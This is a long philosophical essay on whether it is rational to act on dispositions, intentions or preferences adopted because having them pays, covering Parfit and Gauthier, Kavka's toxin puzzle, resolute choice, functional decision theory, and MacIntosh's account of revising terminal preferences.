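Parfit treats the dispute as one between two theories. The Self-interest Theory judges each act by its expected benefit to the agent, while Gauthier's theory calls an act rational if it comes from a disposition that is best for the agent to have. The theories disagree only about acts that are bad for the agent but come from a disposition that is good for her. (Gauthier speaks of satisfying a person's considered preferences, and Parfit assumes that in his examples this coincides with her welfare.)

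### The threat-ignorer and the coconut

Parfit distinguishes three versions of the inference:

- **(A)** If someone acquired a disposition because she reasonably believed that it would make her life go better, it is rational for her to act on it.
- **(B)** If she has reason to believe that acquiring the disposition did make her life go better, it is rational for her to act on it.
- **(C)** If she has reason to believe that having the disposition is making her life go better now, it is rational for her to act on it.

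Gauthier began with (A). In Parfit's case against it, Your Fatal Threat, two men on a desert island can read each other's characters perfectly. One has a bomb and makes himself a threat-fulfiller, who carries out whatever he threatens. He plans to enslave the other man by regularly threatening to set off the bomb. The other can stay free only by becoming a threat-ignorer, who never gives in to a threat. The bomber will see that threats are useless against such a man and should stop making them.

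The second man manages to change himself in this way, but the bomber, in a momentary lapse, still threatens to blow them both up unless the man gives him a coconut. The man acquired his disposition to ignore threats for a good reason, so (A) implies that it is rational for him to refuse, even though he knows that refusing will kill him. Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion.

He later moved to (B), which seems to avoid the problem. Once the bomber has made his threat, the other man no longer has reason to believe that becoming a threat-ignorer made his life go better, so he need not stick to that disposition.

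Parfit then supposes that the man would have died some time ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer, perhaps by obeying an order that proved fatal. As an invented example, he would have died three years ago, and he can expect forty more years if he survives today. If he refuses to hand over the coconut and dies, he will still have lived three years longer than he would have without the disposition. Acquiring it therefore made his life go better, and (B) implies that he should refuse. The forty years he would lose by refusing don't affect this, because (B) compares his life with what it would have been without the disposition, rather than with what it would be if he handed over the coconut.

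Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so the man will soon be free if he hands over the coconut. Without this detail, someone might say that death would be no great loss to a man who would otherwise be a slave.

It would now be rational for him to drop his disposition if he could. Parfit points out that Gauthier's own theory implies this, since he would benefit from a further disposition to drop any trait that becomes disastrous. If it would be irrational to keep the trait, its past usefulness seems a poor reason to die acting on it.

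A disposition to ignore threats except when this would be disastrous might seem more sensible, but it would not have protected the man, because the bomber would have seen the exception and made his threats disastrous enough to fit it. Such an exception would also create a problem for Gauthier elsewhere, because a trustworthy person could claim a similar one whenever keeping her word would be bad for her.

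Under (C), the man can hand over the coconut, because his disposition no longer benefits him. But (C) also changes when it is rational to keep a promise. Parfit thinks Gauthier has shown, at most, that trustworthiness benefits people while they are negotiating agreements. The disposition is therefore still useful to someone who has to keep an old agreement while negotiating a new one. The farmer bound for Florida, however, has no new agreements to make. It would be best for him to stop being trustworthy for a week, so (C) gives him no reason to help his neighbour.

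Gauthier might answer that a trustworthy man cannot stop being trustworthy, and that it can't be rational to do what one is unable to do. Parfit asks us to imagine that the man on the island is unable to give up the coconut. We might pity or excuse him, but his inability wouldn't make it rational to keep it and die. Only his own disposition prevents him from handing it over, and if that were enough to make an act rational, a strong enough compulsion would make any act rational.

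### A useful madness

Defenders of Gauthier may feel that threats are a special case. In Parfit's second example, Schelling's Case, a robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. Giving in is also dangerous, because the robber may kill the whole family to reduce his chance of being caught. The man has a drug that will make him very irrational for a short time. He should take it, because the robber will then see that threats no longer work on him and that he is in no state to call the police.

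While the disposition lasts, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that these acts are useful because they convince the robber that the man is immune to threats. If so, they would be rational on any theory, and the example would not help us choose between theories.

So Parfit changed the case. The robber now watches the father take the drug and knows what it does, so the father's mad acts no longer have to convince him that the father is mad. Suppose, with invented figures, that being mad is worth 100 to the father because of the danger it averts, and that burning his manuscripts and his other mad acts do him 10 worth of harm. The disposition leaves him 90 better off overall, and he couldn't have had its protection without really being mad. But the mad acts are a side effect that contributes nothing to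 the 100, and he would be 10 better off if he somehow refrained from them.

On the theory that Parfit attributes to Gauthier, burning them is still rational because it comes from an advantageous disposition. Parfit finds this more extreme than anything in Hume, who at least required a rational agent to be trying to achieve his aims, whereas the father is trying to frustrate his own. Gauthier also suggested that "rationality" was a technical term in this debate, so ordinary intuitions about madness might not count against his view. Parfit answered that he was using the word in its ordinary sense, and that if Gauthier stipulated a different one, Gauthier's conclusion would be trivial.

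The example shows that acting on a useful disposition is not always rational. But it may not show much about promises. The father only has to swallow the drug, which works whatever he thinks of his later acts. To promise sincerely, a person has to intend to do what she promises, and whether she can form that intention seems to depend on what she thinks of the act.

### The toxin puzzle

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, describes an eccentric billionaire who offers someone a million dollars for an intention. She must intend, at midnight tonight, to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day and do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention, and if she does, the money will be in her account by ten in the morning. She is free to change her mind after that. Her possible results are:

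| | She drinks the toxin | She doesn't drink it |
|---|---|---|
| She intended to at midnight | $1 million and a day's illness | $1 million |
| She didn't intend to | A day's illness | Nothing |

She would do best to intend to drink and then not drink, but she can't plan to do this, because if she expects at midnight to change her mind in the morning, she doesn't intend to drink. She would gladly accept a day's illness for a million dollars, so she might decide to drink. Then she notices that whether she gets the money will already be settled by the afternoon, and that drinking can't affect it.

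The contract rules out tricks such as hiring a hitman to kill her if she fails to drink, signing away her fortune to a political party she detests, or having a hypnotist implant the intention to drink. She can only try to form the intention herself, and Kavka thinks she will fail or find it extremely difficult.

Kavka draws two conclusions from his toxin puzzle, in which a woman is offered a million dollars to intend to drink a toxin, whether or not she then drinks it. First, intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting, rather than commands that people can give themselves whenever they like. Reasons for acting limit what people can intend, just as evidence limits what they can believe, and she has no reason to drink. Second, reasons for *intending* to do something can differ from reasons for *doing* it. The money gives her a reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink,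 so her intention and her act can't both be rational.

According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, philosophers widely but not universally agree that an ordinary rational person could not form the intention to drink the toxin just by deciding to. Those who think she could must find a fault in Kavka's reasoning. According to Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, Gauthier's supporters reject the step from "drinking will not affect the money" to "there is no good reason to drink". Drinking has no good consequences, but there may be a backward-looking reason for it, as there is for keeping a promise, because she rationally formed the intention to drink and everything has turned out as she foresaw.

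The principle behind this is that if it is rational to intend an act in certain circumstances, it is rational to perform the act when those circumstances arise. This applies the disputed inference to a single intention. The usual objection is that intending an act does not by itself create a reason to perform it. The intention was rational because it earned a million dollars, and drinking earns nothing. Levy also considers whether she has made a promise to herself, but he doubts that such a promise would bind her once it had served its purpose.

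If Kavka is right about intentions, Parfit's position has an awkward consequence. Someone who thinks it irrational to keep a promise that no longer benefits her may be unable to promise sincerely, and so unable to have the disposition that both sides agree would be good for her. Parfit accepts that this is fairly plausible for trustworthiness. People might find it easier to become trustworthy if they believed Gauthier's theory.

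### Useful beliefs and true ones

Gauthier once argued, roughly, that people would be better off believing his theory instead of the Self-interest Theory, so even under the Self-interest Theory they should change their minds. He concluded that his theory was the true one.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan pointed out in a letter to Parfit that the argument fails whether or not the Self-interest Theory is true. The two theories contradict each other, so if the Self-interest Theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false. If the Self-interest Theory is false, Gauthier's theory may be true, but a false theory's implication that we should believe it is no evidence that it is true.

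Gauthier later dropped the first premise and argued directly from the benefits of accepting his view. Parfit replies by distinguishing two kinds of reason for a belief. An *epistemic* reason is a fact that makes the belief likely to be true, as wet pavements are a reason to believe that it has rained. A *practical* reason is a benefit of having the belief, as when an athlete will run faster if she thinks she is going to win. If a demon rewarded everyone who believed that acts are rational only when the agent is called Bertie, people would have a practical reason to believe this but no epistemic reason. Different people might also benefit from contradictory beliefs about rationality, which can't all be true.

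The benefits of believing Gauthier's theory could show at most that it is a useful illusion. They might not even make the theory easy to believe, since it is hard to acquire a belief when one's only reason for it is that holding it would be beneficial.

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier answers that this objection treats actions too much like beliefs. Whether a belief is true doesn't depend on how anyone reasons, so a profitable way of forming beliefs can produce false ones. His opponent assumes that acts also have an independent standard, which is whether they are best for the agent from that moment on. Gauthier sees no reason to accept this. Someone who wants her life to go well cares about the whole effect of reasoning one way rather than another, including the opportunities it opens up, such as being able to give assurances that people believe. He therefore judges ways of deliberating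 by their effect on the agent's aim, and calls an act rational if the best way of deliberating would select it.

This avoids Kagan's objection, because Gauthier no longer relies on a theory that he rejects. He proposes an account of what makes acts rational, and usefulness is part of that account. His main argument for preferring it is that it keeps rational deliberation from defeating its own aim. Parfit doesn't regard that kind of self-defeat as a fault in a theory, so the argument is unlikely to persuade him. But Gauthier isn't simply confusing usefulness with truth, which is the mistake Parfit attacked.

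### Commitments that have paid

Gauthier no longer defends acting on every useful disposition. His new account considers whether an act is *intentionally compatible* with what someone has already done, meaning that she could have done those earlier things while intending the later act. The farmer could not have sincerely assured his neighbour of his help while intending to stay at home, so staying at home is incompatible with his assurance.

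A person who has given an assurance should set aside the options incompatible with it and find the best of those that remain. He should then compare how his life will go if he takes that option with how it would have gone if he had never committed himself. It is rational to honour the commitment if he does better with it. If he does worse, the assurance was foolish and he may do whatever is now best.

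*Assure and Threaten* illustrates the test with two assurances. A man promises to meet someone tomorrow whatever happens, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. He would have been better off making no promise, so he may break it. Another man offers $100 for something its owner would have sold for $50. He could have offered less, but he still gains from the exchange, so he should pay the $100.

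The farmer passes the test, since two shared harvests are better for him than one harvest alone. So does the woman with the toxin, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. Gauthier concludes that she should drink. He imagines that the billionaire would also pay someone who spent the night strapped to a couch with a tube in her mouth, ready to deliver the toxin at eight. Most people would think that worth doing. If so, Gauthier says, it must be rational for her to get the same money by making up her mind to drink, which spares her the night on the couch. His opponent can agree that making up her mind would be better, but deny that she can do it or that drinking is rational afterwards.

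The test also gives a sensible result for the burnt manuscripts. In Parfit's revised case, the father could have taken the drug while intending to spare them. Nothing he has committed himself to requires him to burn them, so burning them seems irrational on Gauthier's account too.

Gauthier's test gives different results for threats and assurances. Suppose two neighbours share the upkeep of a lane, and one proposes to stop contributing because the other needs the lane anyway. The second threatens to let it fall into ruin. If the threat fails, carrying it out leaves her with no usable lane, which is worse for her than if she had made no threat and maintained the lane alone. By Gauthier's test, she shouldn't carry it out. Since she knows this in advance, she can't sincerely make the threat. Gauthier accepts that this undermines his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence.

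When assurances are risky, the test can prevent cooperation that would be expected to benefit both people. In one of Gauthier's examples, returning a neighbour's help will leave a farmer with 8 if he is lucky (a probability of 0.8) and 0 if he is not. Without her help he gets 5. Committing himself to return it has an expected value of 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, so he would like to do it. But if he is unlucky, keeping the commitment will leave him worse off than if he had never made it, and the test releases him from it. The neighbour gets 10 if they help each other, 0 if only she helps, and 9 if she works alone. She can foresee that he will return her help only if he is lucky, so helping him has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8 for her. She therefore works alone, and he gets 5.

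Gauthier's remedy is to test whole policies. The farmer might have a policy of giving such assurances and honouring them, and have three lucky years before an unlucky one. Honouring all four assurances would give him 24, compared with 20 if he had never given any. It is therefore rational to honour the fourth, although doing so leaves him 5 worse off in that year. The test also again allows some threats, such as a firm's policy of retaliating against competitors who cut prices. It still excludes what Gauthier calls apocalyptic threats, where carrying out the threat would lose more than the policy could ever gain.

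But the island story seems to be a problem for this version too. If ignoring threats is a policy, the man compares dying today with how his life would have gone without the policy. Without it, he would have died three years ago, so he is better off with the policy and the test requires him to keep the coconut. Gauthier allows people to reconsider when circumstances differ significantly from those they expected, and he could say that the rescue party is such a change. But that reply depends on the rescue party. Without one, the test would still require a man to die for a policy because it had benefited him in the past.

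### Resolute choice and functional decision theory

Edward McClennen approaches the same problem by asking how people carry out plans. A *myopic* chooser picks whatever plan looks best now without asking whether she will follow it. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will want later and considers only plans she expects to follow. A *resolute* chooser adopts the best plan and then follows it because she adopted it, even if she would otherwise prefer to do something else when the time comes.

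Suppose that a day's illness and a night on the couch are each as bad as losing $10,000 (an invented figure). The myopic chooser plans to collect the money and pour the toxin away, so the scanner detects no intention to drink and she gets nothing. The sophisticated chooser knows that she won't drink, so she can't intend to. She also gets nothing unless the billionaire allows the couch, which would leave her with the equivalent of $980,000 after the night on it and the illness. The resolute chooser intends to drink and does, which leaves her with the equivalent of $990,000 without using the couch.

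McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, argues similarly that people in a society can gain by treating shared rules as real constraints. But the standard theory of rational choice lets them treat a rule only as a maxim, to be followed when it gives good results in the case at hand, so they have to settle for a second-best outcome.

This is most persuasive when the later self also gains from the whole plan, as the woman with the toxin does. It is less clear what reason she has to stay resolute once the money is in the bank. Bermúdez (2010), in *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory*, argues that making room for resolute choice involves a clash of perspectives, which brings two tasks of a theory of rationality, assessing choices and guiding them, into conflict. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises both McClennen's and Gauthier's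 answers to Kavka.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) defend a theory that doesn't need an earlier plan or promise. They contrast it with the two standard theories, *causal decision theory*, which ranks acts by what they would bring about, and *evidential decision theory*, which ranks acts by how good the news would be if the agent learned she had performed them. *Functional decision theory* treats a decision as the output of a procedure that may also be running elsewhere, for instance in the mind of someone predicting the agent. It recommends the output that would have the best results wherever the procedure, or an accurate model of it, is running.

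Two working calculators will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, even if neither affects the other. If we imagine one correctly giving a different answer, we have to imagine the other giving it too. Similarly, an agent who plays a prisoner's dilemma against someone who reasons exactly as she does shouldn't imagine that one could cooperate while the other defects. She should cooperate if mutual cooperation brings each of them $1,000,000 and mutual defection brings each $1,000.

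Their example closest to the farmer comes from Parfit. A woman is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 when they arrive. The driver can't enforce the agreement but detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. Under both causal and evidential decision theory, she should not pay once she is safe in the city. If she follows either theory, she knows in the desert that she won't pay, so she can't honestly say she will, and the driver will almost certainly leave her there.

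If the driver makes mistakes equally often about honest and dishonest people, we can work out the expected loss for each kind of person:

- someone who would pay loses 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990;
- someone who wouldn't pay loses 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000.

Under functional decision theory, the hitchhiker should pay even when she is standing at the cash machine. When she imagines not paying, she also imagines that the driver foresaw this and drove off without her. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it would be rational to bind oneself to an act in advance, it should also be rational to act predictably as though one had done so. On this view, she does not need to make herself irrational, as Parfit's father does, or rely on an earlier intention, as Gauthier's farmer does.

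The argument depends on saying what would happen if a procedure gave a different output from the one it gives, which is like saying what would follow if a sum had a different answer. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this, and call it the theory's main drawback. They reply that people handle such questions fairly well in practice, since people can tell when someone is predicting them and take the prediction into consideration.

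### A bomb in the left-hand box

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* gives an even starker case than the coconut. Someone must take one of two open boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs her $100. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb there because she predicted that the person would take the right-hand box, and she left a note saying so. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. Nobody else is left in the universe, and no one will predict this person's choices again.

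Under functional decision theory, she should take the left-hand box, even though it contains the bomb, because if her decision procedure selected that box, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen this and put nothing in it, and she would have saved $100. MacAskill objects that she can see the bomb. He says that someone who knows exactly what each option will lead to should choose the one with the better outcome for her, and that any plausible theory must imply this.

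Defenders of functional decision theory reply that MacAskill has picked the one case in a trillion trillion in which a very good way of choosing goes wrong. Someone who would take the left-hand box whatever she saw in it almost never finds a bomb there, while someone who would take the right-hand box pays $100 every time. Before the prediction is made, it is better to be disposed to take the left-hand box unless one's life is worth more than a trillion trillion times $100, or $10²⁶. People accept much larger risks of death for smaller savings when they drive across town to a cheaper shop.

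The reply is correct about what to be like before the prediction, but the person in front of the boxes knows that she is in the rare case and has nothing to gain by dying. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes the underlying objection with an example in which nobody dies. A predictor puts a million dollars in one of two transparent boxes if she expects the chooser to leave behind the $1,000 in the other. People who leave the $1,000 usually get the million, but Schwarz thinks their choice is irrational because taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more. On his view, being the kind of person who gets good opportunities is different from choosing well among the opportunities one has.

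Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to what people will choose, not to some arbitrary feature such as their names, so anyone can get the million by being someone who predictably leaves the $1,000. They also deny that taking both boxes is "always" better in any neutral sense. It is better if we imagine the choice changing while the prediction stays the same, which they think is the wrong thing to imagine. But when a bomb is in plain view, most people will find it very hard to imagine the prediction changing along with the choice.

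### What both sides accept

MacAskill complains that it is unclear whether functional decision theory is meant to assess acts, people or ways of deciding. If it assesses ways of deciding, its defenders have much less to disagree about with causal decision theorists. A causal decision theorist stranded in the desert would gladly accept a device that forced her to pay the driver on arrival. Parfit likewise notes that, according to both the Self-interest Theory and Gauthier's theory, people should acquire the dispositions that are best for them.

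The farmer can therefore ask in spring whether it would be good for him to be someone who returns help, and answer by comparing harvests, without first deciding whether his week of work in his neighbour's field would be rational. We can judge bad dispositions the same way. The vengeful woman's temper can be bad for her whether or not each act of revenge was irrational.

The dispute about acts does affect one part of the farmer's calculation. If people can't sincerely intend what they expect to have no reason to do, a farmer who agrees with Parfit may find it harder to become trustworthy than one who agrees with Gauthier. He has to weigh that difficulty against the disposition's benefits.

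## Adopting a new terminal value because having it pays

The farmer who agrees with Parfit would have a reason to honour his assurance if, when the time came, he wanted to return his neighbour's help for its own sake. *Preference's Progress* (MacIntosh 1991) argues that someone in this position should change what he wants. Gauthier thought the act was rational because the disposition behind it was, whereas MacIntosh keeps the ordinary view that a rational choice is the one that best serves the chooser's preferences. He applies this view to two choices. The farmer first works out which preferences he should have in order to best satisfy his present ones, and acquires those. He then does whatever best serves his new preferences, so he never acts against what he wants at the time.

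A set of preferences is rational to have, by MacIntosh's test, if having some other set wouldn't satisfy the first set better. The test compares preferences in the same way that dispositions were compared earlier. The values U(h) still come from the ends a person has now, even though she will rank the same lives differently after the change.

### The Deterrence Dilemma

MacIntosh (1992) develops the idea in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, using a case that Kavka and Gauthier had also discussed. The leader of a nuclear power wants as few people as possible to be harmed on any side. An enemy will attack unless she would retaliate, and the enemy can tell whether she would. If the enemy attacks, her own people will die whatever she does, and retaliating would only kill the enemy's people too, leaving nobody to deter. She therefore expects not to retaliate,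 and the enemy knows this.

Count each population as 50 units of harm. If she would hold back, the enemy attacks and the harm is 50. If she would retaliate, suppose the chance of an attack falls to 0.01. The expected harm is then 0.01 × 100 = 1. (These adapt MacIntosh's own figures.) More generally, if the chance of an attack is q when she would hold back and p when she would retaliate, readiness to retaliate reduces expected harm when

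$$100p < 50q, \quad\text{so}\quad p < \frac{q}{2}$$

Her readiness has to more than halve the chance of an attack, because it doubles the harm if one comes.

Gauthier concluded that it was rational for her both to intend to retaliate and to do so. Mark Vorobej replied that retaliating is irrational, so intending to retaliate must be irrational too. MacIntosh's solution is for her to change her preferences so that she still wants the least harm, except after an attack, when she prefers retaliating to sparing the enemy. Acquiring this preference serves the one she starts with, since it cuts the expected harm from 50 to 1. If the attack comes anyway, retaliating serves the preference she then has. She can sincerely intend to retaliate because she expects to want to if she is attacked.

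This preference is still too crude. She would retaliate even if she learned after the attack that the enemy's missiles were on an automatic timer and nothing about her could have stopped them. MacIntosh therefore narrows the exception to attackers whom her readiness could have deterred. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the enemy is locked into attacking, and that otherwise the enemy responds to her as before, except that it is certain to attack without the threat.

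| What she would do after an attack | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| Spare every attacker | 50 |
| Retaliate against every attacker | 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 1 = 2.98 |
| Retaliate only against attackers she could have deterred | 0.02 × 50 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.98 |

The refinement reduces the expected harm because an enemy who can be deterred has just as much to fear from her. If such an enemy attacks anyway, that doesn't show her readiness was useless, since it lowered the chance of an attack to 1 per cent, not to zero.

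The refinement works only if she can tell the two kinds of attacker apart and an enemy can't choose which kind to be. MacIntosh stipulates the second condition. Without it, an enemy could put its missiles on a timer and attack in safety, much as Parfit's bomber could have exploited an exception for disastrous threats. The whole argument also assumes that the enemy can read her preferences. If she could bluff, she would do better to keep her old preference and pretend to have changed it.

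MacIntosh wants the change to be as small as possible, a "minimum mutilation" of what the agent valued before. She doesn't come to enjoy destruction, and she still acts to prevent harm in every other situation. Similarly, he thinks the woman in Kavka's toxin puzzle should come to prefer drinking this particular toxin but go on avoiding all other nausea.

### Wanting something for itself, for an ulterior reason

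If the leader wanted retaliation only as a means of preventing attacks, she would lose interest in it as soon as an attack came, because retaliating could no longer prevent that attack. The enemy would foresee this and would not be deterred. Her preference can deter an attack only if she wants retaliation for its own sake.

MacIntosh's argument depends on the difference between why someone acquired a preference and what she prefers the thing for. The leader has an instrumental reason to acquire her preference, but the preference itself is terminal, since she will want retaliation whether or not it leads to anything. Schmidtz's surgeon also had an ulterior reason for choosing an end that she later pursued for its own sake. MacIntosh goes further than Schmidtz in thinking that rationality can *require* someone to replace a terminal value she already has.

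He says that philosophers have recognised three grounds for preferring something, x, and he adds a fourth:

1. x is objectively good.
2. x has a property that one already values for itself, as when someone who loves old houses discovers a new one to love.
3. x would bring about something one already wants.
4. *Preferring* x would bring about something one already wants.

Retaliation in the dilemma fails the middle two for someone who hates harm, and presumably the first. It passes only the fourth.

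Less dramatic cases have the same structure. MacIntosh describes a teenager who wants to be accepted but learns that others will accept him only if he stops depending on their approval. He borrows another example from Schmidtz, a man who wants to be attractive to women but is unattractive because the wish shows. MacIntosh (2001), in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, calls such values *self-effacing*, meaning that keeping them is wrong by their own standard.

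In a prisoner's dilemma, the new preference has to be for the right thing. Coming to like mutual cooperation best may not be enough to give both players a reason to cooperate. Suppose each values mutual cooperation at 40, exploiting the other at 30, mutual defection at 20 and being exploited at 10. If they choose in secret, and each thinks the other equally likely to cooperate or defect, cooperating has an expected value of 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 25, and defecting has an expected value of 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 20 = 25. Neither has a reason to cooperate without some ground for expecting the other to.

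MacIntosh's players instead come to want to cooperate for its own sake with people who have suitable preferences, more than they want to exploit them. They still prefer to defect against anyone who always defects, anyone who always cooperates, and anyone they expect to defect this time. This isn't a very attractive character, but the players originally wanted less time in jail, which gave them reason to give up only as much as would get the other player to cooperate.

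### Once deterrence has failed

After an attack, the leader's new preference no longer seems to serve its purpose. She acquired it to prevent harm, but it has not done so, and acting on it will cause more harm. So it seems she should drop it.

MacIntosh replies that the agent no longer has the preference that would make changing back worthwhile. She now prefers retaliating to sparing the enemy, and if she changed back she would spare them, so by her present preferences changing back would be a mistake. This is convincing if the change was complete, and it gives his proposal an advantage over Gauthier's original one, in which a constrained maximiser keeps her old preferences. Once the other player has cooperated, her disposition can only make her pass up a gain, so the same preferences that gave her reason to adopt it now give her reason to abandon it. MacIntosh considers making the disposition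 irrevocable, but then she cooperates only because she can't do otherwise.

On MacIntosh's account, the leader has changed her whole preference ranking and acts on what she most prefers, not on a single desire that conflicts with the rest. Kavka called even this corruption. He distinguished three things a person might arrange: to act against their preferences, to have one discordant preference and act on it, or to have a new set of attitudes by which retaliation is best. MacIntosh agrees that the first two would make the leader irrational. But he says that if only her preferences change and her beliefs stay responsive to evidence, she has become worse only by the standard of her old preferences, which required the change.

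That answer is only half right. Her old preferences favoured *having* the new one, but they never favoured retaliating, because it adds another 50 deaths to the first 50. MacIntosh has shown that she can act consistently at every moment, but this gives no reason to reject the view that her original concern for human life still bears on what she should do after the attack. For example, suppose the drug had made the father in Parfit's example want his manuscripts burnt, instead of making him burn them because he wanted to preserve them. If he then wanted that more than anything else, burning them would be rational by MacIntosh's standard, though the man who took the drug would have lost just as much.

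She does not have to deceive herself either. She believes throughout that retaliation will kill millions, and only her attitude to those deaths changes. This answers the charge of bad faith, which is that nobody could hate harm and then willingly cause it without pretending that it wasn't harm. Changing a *belief* for its benefits would have meant ignoring the evidence, but MacIntosh finds no such standard for terminal preferences. It is harder to establish whether terminal preferences have a standard of their own, though Hume's claim that passions represent nothing would, if true, settle the question in MacIntosh's favour.

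### Whether anyone could do it

People can't usually start wanting something by deciding to. MacIntosh replies that preferences can change without a decision. Someone who sees good evidence that it is raining comes to believe it without deciding to, along with what follows from it, such as that the streets are wet. In the same way, he says, a fully rational agent who saw that a new preference would serve her present ones would come to have it. His example is a man who learns that the people he hates never stole from him and loses all his hostile attitudes toward them at once.

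These comparisons don't support him as much as he needs. The man stops hating those people because he has learned something about them, and evidence of rain is evidence about the weather. The leader has learned only that wanting to retaliate would be useful, which tells her nothing new about retaliation itself. People don't generally come to believe something when they learn that believing it would be useful.

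MacIntosh's fallback is that the agent can acquire the preference by conditioning or some other indirect means, taking into account any harm this does. In the first version of the dilemma, revising her preference prevents 49 units of expected harm, so any process that does less harm than that is worthwhile. This is sound, and most people would probably have to do it this way. It doesn't help with the toxin, where the deadline is midnight and the contract forbids hypnosis. MacIntosh concedes that some people may be unable to want the toxin, and says that they would be foolish to buy a house in expectation of the million dollars. He adds that they are not ideally rational, though they have an excuse. But they fall short of ideal rationality only if a preference's usefulness is the kind of reason preferences ought to respond to, which the objection denies.

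MacIntosh is stricter about one of Schmidtz's cases than Schmidtz is. A man who only wants to survive gets bored and careless, so he comes to want children, which gives him a further motive to stay alive. MacIntosh thinks a fully rational man who wanted survival that much wouldn't have grown careless about it. He considers it sensible to acquire a new end to manage one's own weaknesses, but thinks a rational agent wouldn't need to. He is interested instead in cases where a preference changes what *other people* do.

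### Whether values should answer to their objects

Kavka also worried that if each preference is justified only by serving an earlier one, it is unclear why satisfying any of them should matter. He thought preferences had to be grounded in features of the things preferred.

MacIntosh answers the regress by arguing that a chain of justifications can start with a preference that has none. For example, one child may be born liking chocolate and another liking anything but chocolate. Each cares whether she gets what she likes, because that is what having a preference is, and each may keep her preference unless having a different one would better satisfy it. Having an instrumental reason for a preference doesn't make the preference itself instrumental, so people can still value things for their own sake.

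The worry is more serious if some things really are better than others and preferences are supposed to reflect this. Retaliation is then just as bad after the leader comes to want it as before. MacIntosh points out that a believer in objective value faces the dilemma too, since *having* the preference could be objectively good even if retaliating was objectively bad. He suggests that retaliating must also be preferable in these circumstances, because one can rightly prefer only what is preferable.

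That doesn't follow, because the leader may instead have a practical reason to acquire a mistaken preference, just as the athlete had a practical reason to believe that she would win. In his 2001 paper, MacIntosh considers this response on behalf of the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that desires are rational only if they aim at what is good. MacIntosh objects that it makes forming the preference both rational, because doing so leads to a good outcome, and irrational, because the preference is for a bad one. But a follower of Nagel can say that going to the hypnotist is rational and the resulting preference is not. MacIntosh's fourth ground therefore withstands this response only if nothing about retaliation itself could make it a mistake to want it.

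### Preferences about preferences

Before she changes, the leader wants to *have* a preference for retaliation. This is a second-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have. Harry Frankfurt wrote in 1971 that the ability to form second-order desires seems peculiar to human beings (quoted in course notes from Pomona College). His best-known example is an unwilling addict, who wants the drug and wants not to want it. Richard Jeffrey's *Preference among Preferences* (The Journal of Philosophy, 1974) took up the idea within decision theory, where we can describe the addict as having a preference he would prefer not to have.

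The leader differs from the addict in two ways. The addict's second-order desire is usually taken to show which of his conflicting desires he sides with, while the leader's is purely instrumental, and she would drop it if the enemy disarmed. And if she succeeds in changing her values, her conflict ends and she has no reason, by her new values, to regret the change, while the addict goes on wanting what he wishes he didn't.

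Howard Sobel pointed out to MacIntosh a gap in his argument. A good argument that it would be preferable to prefer x seems to support preferring *to prefer* x, which is not the same as preferring x. The addict, for example, accepts an excellent argument for not wanting the drug and still wants it. MacIntosh answers that in cases like the Deterrence Dilemma, showing that a preference for x is preferable does amount to showing that x is preferable. This restates his fourth ground more than it defends it. The gap doesn't matter to someone prepared to change her preferences by conditioning, since she needs a reason only to undergo the process.

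### What remains fixed

Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, call a preference fundamental if none of a person's other preferences, together with her beliefs, grounds or justifies it. They argue that such preferences change, and that learning something can cause the change without justifying it. A sociable man who receives a letter about a death in the family may lose his taste for company, though the letter contained nothing about parties. The leader's new preference is fundamental because, once she has it, nothing else she wants supports it.

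In their own model, whether a preference changes depends on how committed the person is to it and how intense the experience opposing it is. Two medical students, Doyle and Paris, both prefer medicine to physics and both see a patient die, an experience of intensity 7 that pushes them towards physics. Doyle's commitment to medicine is 6, so he switches, while Paris's is 8, so she stays. When preferences change, they change in whatever way overrides the least commitment, which resembles MacIntosh's minimum mutilation. But no preference in the model changes because the change would benefit the person. On their account, resistance to change is also useful, since someone whose preferences shifted with every bad day could never finish a degree.

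Even if the leader may replace her terminal values, her present values alone determine whether a change is worth making. She might come to like being attacked, and so be satisfied whatever happened, but MacIntosh rules this out because a rational agent doesn't aim at having satisfied preferences. The utilities only represent what she wants and how much. She wants fewer deaths, and coming to like attacks would save nobody.

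Not everyone accepts that present values should have this authority. Strohmaier and Messerli describe a woman, Anne, who now assigns a utility of 2 to travelling and 1 to settling down with a child. She used to assign the reverse, and may well do so again once she has a child. Richard Pettigrew proposes that she take a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and possible future selves. With weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, settling down scores 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.4 and travelling scores 0.1 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.6, so she travels. If her future self valued settling down at more than about 2.7, she would settle down instead. By MacIntosh's reasoning, that future self's satisfaction counts only if Anne now cares about it or about something it affects. Strohmaier and Messerli observe that asking Anne which preferences she would prefer to have doesn't settle the matter, because having a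 child could change her second-order preferences too.

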